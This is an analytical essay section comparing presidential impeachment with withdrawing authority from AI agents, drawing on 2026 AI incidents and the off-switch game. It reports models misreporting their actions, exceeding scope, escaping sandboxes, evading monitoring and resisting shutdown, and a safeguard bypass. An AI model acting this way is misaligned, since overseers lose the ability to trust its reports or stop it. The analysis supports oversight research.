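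Removing a president through impeachment usually takes more than a simple majority. In the United States, a majority of the House of Representatives can impeach a president, but two-thirds of the senators present must vote to convict, and the Senate has never convicted a president.

South Korea also requires a two-thirds majority, or 200 of the 300 members of its National Assembly. After Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, the opposition held 192 seats, so it needed at least eight votes from his own party. According to *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* (2024), the first impeachment vote, on 7 December, failed for lack of a quorum. The second passed a week later with 204 votes, although a poll released the day before had found that 85 percent of the public disapproved of what Yoon had done. If five members had switched their votes, he would have kept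 his powers. The vote only suspended him, and the Constitutional Court did not remove him until April.

A high vote threshold doesn't always make removal slow, and it matters only if legislators can meet and vote. On 7 December 2022, Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, announced that he was dissolving Congress, a few hours before it was due to vote on removing him. The armed forces and police refused to support him. Congress met anyway and removed him that afternoon with 101 votes, 14 more than it needed. Fujimori had made the same kind of announcement thirty years earlier, but the army supported him and Congress couldn't use its building.

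An AI system has none of this protection. A principal can legally end an agent's authority at any time, so a health ministry can switch off its medicine-buying agent without a two-thirds vote.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Withdrawing authority takes four steps. Someone has to notice a problem, decide to act, cut off the holder's access to power, and have someone else take over the work. The first three steps resemble what Chin and colleagues call a control loop, made up of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each can fail. Information may arrive late or distorted, the people in charge may be unable to decide, or they may intervene at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

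The first step should be easier with an AI system than with a president, because its operator can log everything it does and test it before giving it any authority. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in these tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI shelved the release, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

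But the faults that OpenAI found would be the hardest for a principal to notice once the system was at work. An agent that misreports its actions corrupts the record its overseers read, and one that exceeds its scope may look like a hard worker. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at finishing difficult tasks without giving up early, and Jain said it was hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. The ministry might at first be relieved if its agent found a way round a frozen budget and the hospitals got their antibiotics.

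Logs can have gaps too. In October 2026 the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It isn't clear how many of them had already noticed it.

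An incumbent's opponents are often better placed to notice misused authority than the people overseeing an AI system. Legislators, journalists and rival politicians all gain from exposing a president, and a self-coup is hard to miss once it starts because it involves visible acts, such as soldiers surrounding a building. The medicine-buying agent has no political rivals who would gain from exposing it.

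### Deciding to act

An operator can decide alone to withdraw an AI system's authority, and this is the step at which AI systems look least like presidents. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to Digital Trends, the second pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable systems.

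OpenAI was acting on its own systems in these two pauses and when it decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. This doesn't show that anyone outside the company could have stopped those systems against its wishes. Similarly, a president who voluntarily withdraws an emergency decree hasn't shown that the legislature could have forced him to. The public was also poorly placed to judge whether the September pause had lasted long enough, because OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and didn't announce this until 23 October.

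The suspension of Claude Fable 5 comes closer to a test of outside power. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic said the same day that it disagreed with the order but was complying. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as DW reported, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

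An outside body can have an AI system withdrawn from use within hours, at least when it has legal power over the company and the company obeys. The government could not withdraw the system itself, so it sent a letter, and Anthropic's staff carried out the withdrawal. Peru's Congress had also passed a lawful measure to take back some of the authority it had delegated to Fujimori, but he had a reason to refuse and the army's support.

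It is harder to judge whether the decision was a good one. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and officials may have known things they left out of the letter. But the letter gave no specific reasons, and nobody had to persuade a court or a legislature before hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model.

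A supermajority rule exists partly to prevent decisions like that. If legislators could remove a president with a letter, they would do it too often. A low threshold is less worrying for an AI system, because withdrawing its authority doesn't overrule voters, but mistaken withdrawals still harm the people who rely on it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and asked for a statutory process with clear technical grounds. Such a process would reduce mistaken withdrawals but also delay justified ones.

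The episode ended in a negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised the government early access to important new models, faster warnings about weaknesses in its safeguards, and computing power for official testing. A government can use the threat of withdrawing a system to get better terms, as legislatures do with presidents.

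### Cutting off access

After a legislature votes to remove a president, other people still have to stop obeying him. Yoon's guards kept investigators away from his residence for weeks after the impeachment vote. A ministry can withdraw an AI agent's authority without physical force, by canceling its passwords, closing its bank account and telling suppliers to ignore its messages. This could take less than an hour if the ministry knows where the agent has access.

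That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The agent may have set up automatic payments that continue without it, or passed tasks to other agents that have their own passwords. The same model may also be built into products that the ministry bought from someone else. When the Pentagon told its contractors in March 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the contracts lawyer Franklin Turner told Reuters it was "really hard for most vendors to certify" that they had removed the company from their entire supply chain. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* (2026) gives the example of a contractor that can't tell whether its software contains open-source code from Anthropic.

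The available controls may also be too broad to carry out a decision precisely. The order on Fable 5 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. A ministry could face the same problem if it wanted to stop its agent from dealing with one suspect supplier but could only turn off the whole system. It would then be tempted to leave the agent running. Somebody has to build narrower controls beforehand, such as a separate switch for each supplier or for payments above a certain size.

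Access matters more than the factors above if the system can run on computers its principal doesn't control. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 because customers reach it through Anthropic or a few large cloud companies. Developers can't recall a model once they have published it for anyone to download. A ministry that runs such a model on its own machines can turn off its copy, but the government can't do much about the others.

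OpenAI's September incident began with a failure at this step, when the research model reached the internet from an environment meant to limit it. Before resuming training, the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. This is a sensible way to look for flaws, but it reveals only those that the testing agents find and report, so it works less well on a system more capable than the testers.

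### Replacing the work

A president is easier to replace than an AI agent that people rely on, because constitutions name a successor in advance. South Korea's prime minister became acting president on the evening of the impeachment vote, and Peru's vice-president took over from Castillo on the day he was removed. Tax offices and hospitals stayed open because the president had never done their work himself. An AI agent often has no named successor, and removing it can interrupt services because it does the work itself.

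The best evidence on how hard it is to withdraw an AI system's authority comes from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Claude was the first AI model approved for use on classified American military networks, where it mainly sorted and summarized intelligence. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that the Pentagon would stop using the company's products within six months.

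The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military kept using Claude in the war. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove it, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only she could grant exemptions, and only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

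Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, describes officials who went back to searching large datasets with Excel, and others who put off the change because they expected the two sides to settle. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to go through data. Palantir, a software company, had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, the military's main platform for intelligence and targeting. It would have to rebuild those parts. One contractor, Joe Saunders, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

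The Pentagon was faster than that, but it still missed its deadline. On 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 5 October, a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael said that Maven had switched months earlier, but the BBC's sources said that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in the week before the October statement, and that Claude had been part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

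Seven months is a long time to keep using a system after officially calling it an unacceptable risk. But the dispute was about contract terms, and neither side claimed that Claude had exceeded its authority. If it had started altering targeting data, commanders would presumably have stopped using it much sooner and accepted the disruption. The case is good evidence of how long an orderly replacement takes, but weaker evidence of how quickly authority could be withdrawn in an emergency.

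It also shows that although an AI system can't sue over its withdrawal, its supplier can, as Anthropic did. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a federal judge in California sided with the company on 27 August over wider government restrictions, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one. The Pentagon could therefore continue to exclude Claude. If one appeals judge had voted differently, Anthropic might have won Claude's return to a government that no longer wanted it.

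Not everyone found the change hard. Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons for the Pentagon, said it expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on a single supplier of language models for any of its work (quoted in KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Fable 5 was also easy to do without, because it had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models were still available.

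Keeping several suppliers makes it easier to drop one of them, but not to stop using AI. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In Peterson's formal model, stopping is hard because a government under pressure to modernize builds its procedures around AI, and later governments inherit workflows that they can't cut back far enough, even after the pressure has gone.

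### What dependence does to the decision

A simple rule connects the cost of replacement to the decision. A principal should withdraw a system when the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss is greater than the cost of withdrawal:

p × L > C

Suppose a ministry's medicine-buying AI agent would cause a loss of 100 if it went rogue. In the agent's first month, the ministry could go back to its old methods at a cost of 2, so a 2 percent chance of that loss would justify withdrawal. Five years later, the old staff have left and withdrawal would cost 40, so the chance would have to reach 40 percent.

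That greatly changes how much evidence is needed. Suppose officials initially put the chance that the agent is dangerous at 1 percent, and warning signs, such as a missing log, are ten times as likely with a dangerous agent as with a safe one. If the signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the agent is dangerous by ten.

| Cost of withdrawal | Probability of harm needed | Warning signs needed |
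|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1 (which raises the probability to 9%) |
| 40 | 40% | 2 (50%) |
| 60 | 60% | 3 (91%) |

A ministry that depends on an agent can therefore be acting rationally when it ignores the first missing log. If the agent is dangerous, it gains the time until a second or third warning sign, which is most useful if it can affect which signs its overseers see.

Dependence looks less bad once the rule accounts for the greater harm a widely used system could do. An agent that supplies every hospital in the country can do more harm than one that supplies three. If the potential loss grew from 100 to 400 while the cost of withdrawal grew from 2 to 40, the threshold would rise only from 2 percent to 10 percent. Growing dependence raises the evidence needed to justify withdrawal only when the cost of withdrawal grows proportionally faster than the damage the system could do. That seems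 likely for office work that people forget how to do, and less likely for weapons.

The people who decide may also not bear the losses in the formula. An official who turns off a harmless agent will be blamed for the empty shelves everyone can see, but if she leaves a dangerous one on, she can say that nobody else objected either. Members of Yoon's party had a similar problem in December 2024, since a vote to impeach would immediately anger their own voters, while the benefit would be spread across the whole country.

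The ministry can keep the cost of withdrawal down by retaining a few trained buyers and a second supplier. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of a warning that puts the probability of harm at 30 percent. By the same arithmetic, if withdrawal costs 40, the ministry will keep the agent and accept an expected loss of 30. If the fallback reduces the cost of withdrawal to 2, the ministry will switch the agent off and lose only 2. The fallback saves 28 in a year with such a warning, or 2.8 a year on average, so it's worth having if it costs less than 2.8 a year. In most years, though, it will look like waste to a finance minister seeking savings.

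### When a system has reason to accept being switched off

This section has so far treated the AI system as playing no part in its own removal. Presidents do play a part in theirs, and removing them is much easier when they don't resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory to analyze when a machine would have reason to allow itself to be switched off.

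In their game, a robot is considering an action that might be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the person. The person knows what that is, but the robot isn't sure.

Suppose the medicine-buying agent is considering a large order from a new supplier. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the order would be worth 10 to the ministry and a 40 percent chance that it would do 10 worth of damage. If it places the order at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits, an official who knows the supplier will allow the order when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the average result is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent does best by waiting, because the official can use the off switch to prevent a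 bad order.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot with this aim never does worse by waiting for the person's decision, as long as the person decides correctly. It does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

The result depends on the agent's uncertainty. If the agent is certain that the order is good, it expects the official's approval and gains nothing by waiting for it. Any small drawback to waiting, such as a day's delay, is then enough to make it act at once.

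Whether an agent should defer also depends on the official's judgement. If she is right with probability *q*, whether the order is good or bad, and the agent is more than 50 percent confident that the order is good, waiting is better only when *q* is greater than the agent's confidence. An agent that is 60 percent sure should defer to an official who is right 70 percent of the time, but one that is 95 percent sure should not. A highly capable system might be right to be that confident, while a badly trained one might be just as confident and wrong. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes the second point, arguing that a robot can lose its reason to accept shutdown if its developers have given it a mistaken picture of what people might want.

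The official may also know less than the agent, as in most of the delegation compared here. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) changes the game so that each side sees only part of the situation. In this version, even if the robot completely shares the person's aims and the person is perfectly rational, the robot can sometimes do best by avoiding the off switch, because it knows something she doesn't.

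The most basic assumption is that the robot has no aim except the person's good. If training has led an agent to value full shelves for their own sake, it gains nothing from being stopped, whatever the official knows. Developers don't build today's language models like the robot in the game, so whether a model accepts shutdown has to be tested. In tests in 2025 and 2026, many models accepted being shut down, but some did not do so reliably, even when explicitly instructed to.

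In the game, a person who switches the robot off loses only the action it would have taken. The ministry's official loses more if she can stop a bad order only by withdrawing the whole agent. If that loss is 40, she will let through any single order that would do less than 40 in damage, however willing the agent is to stop.
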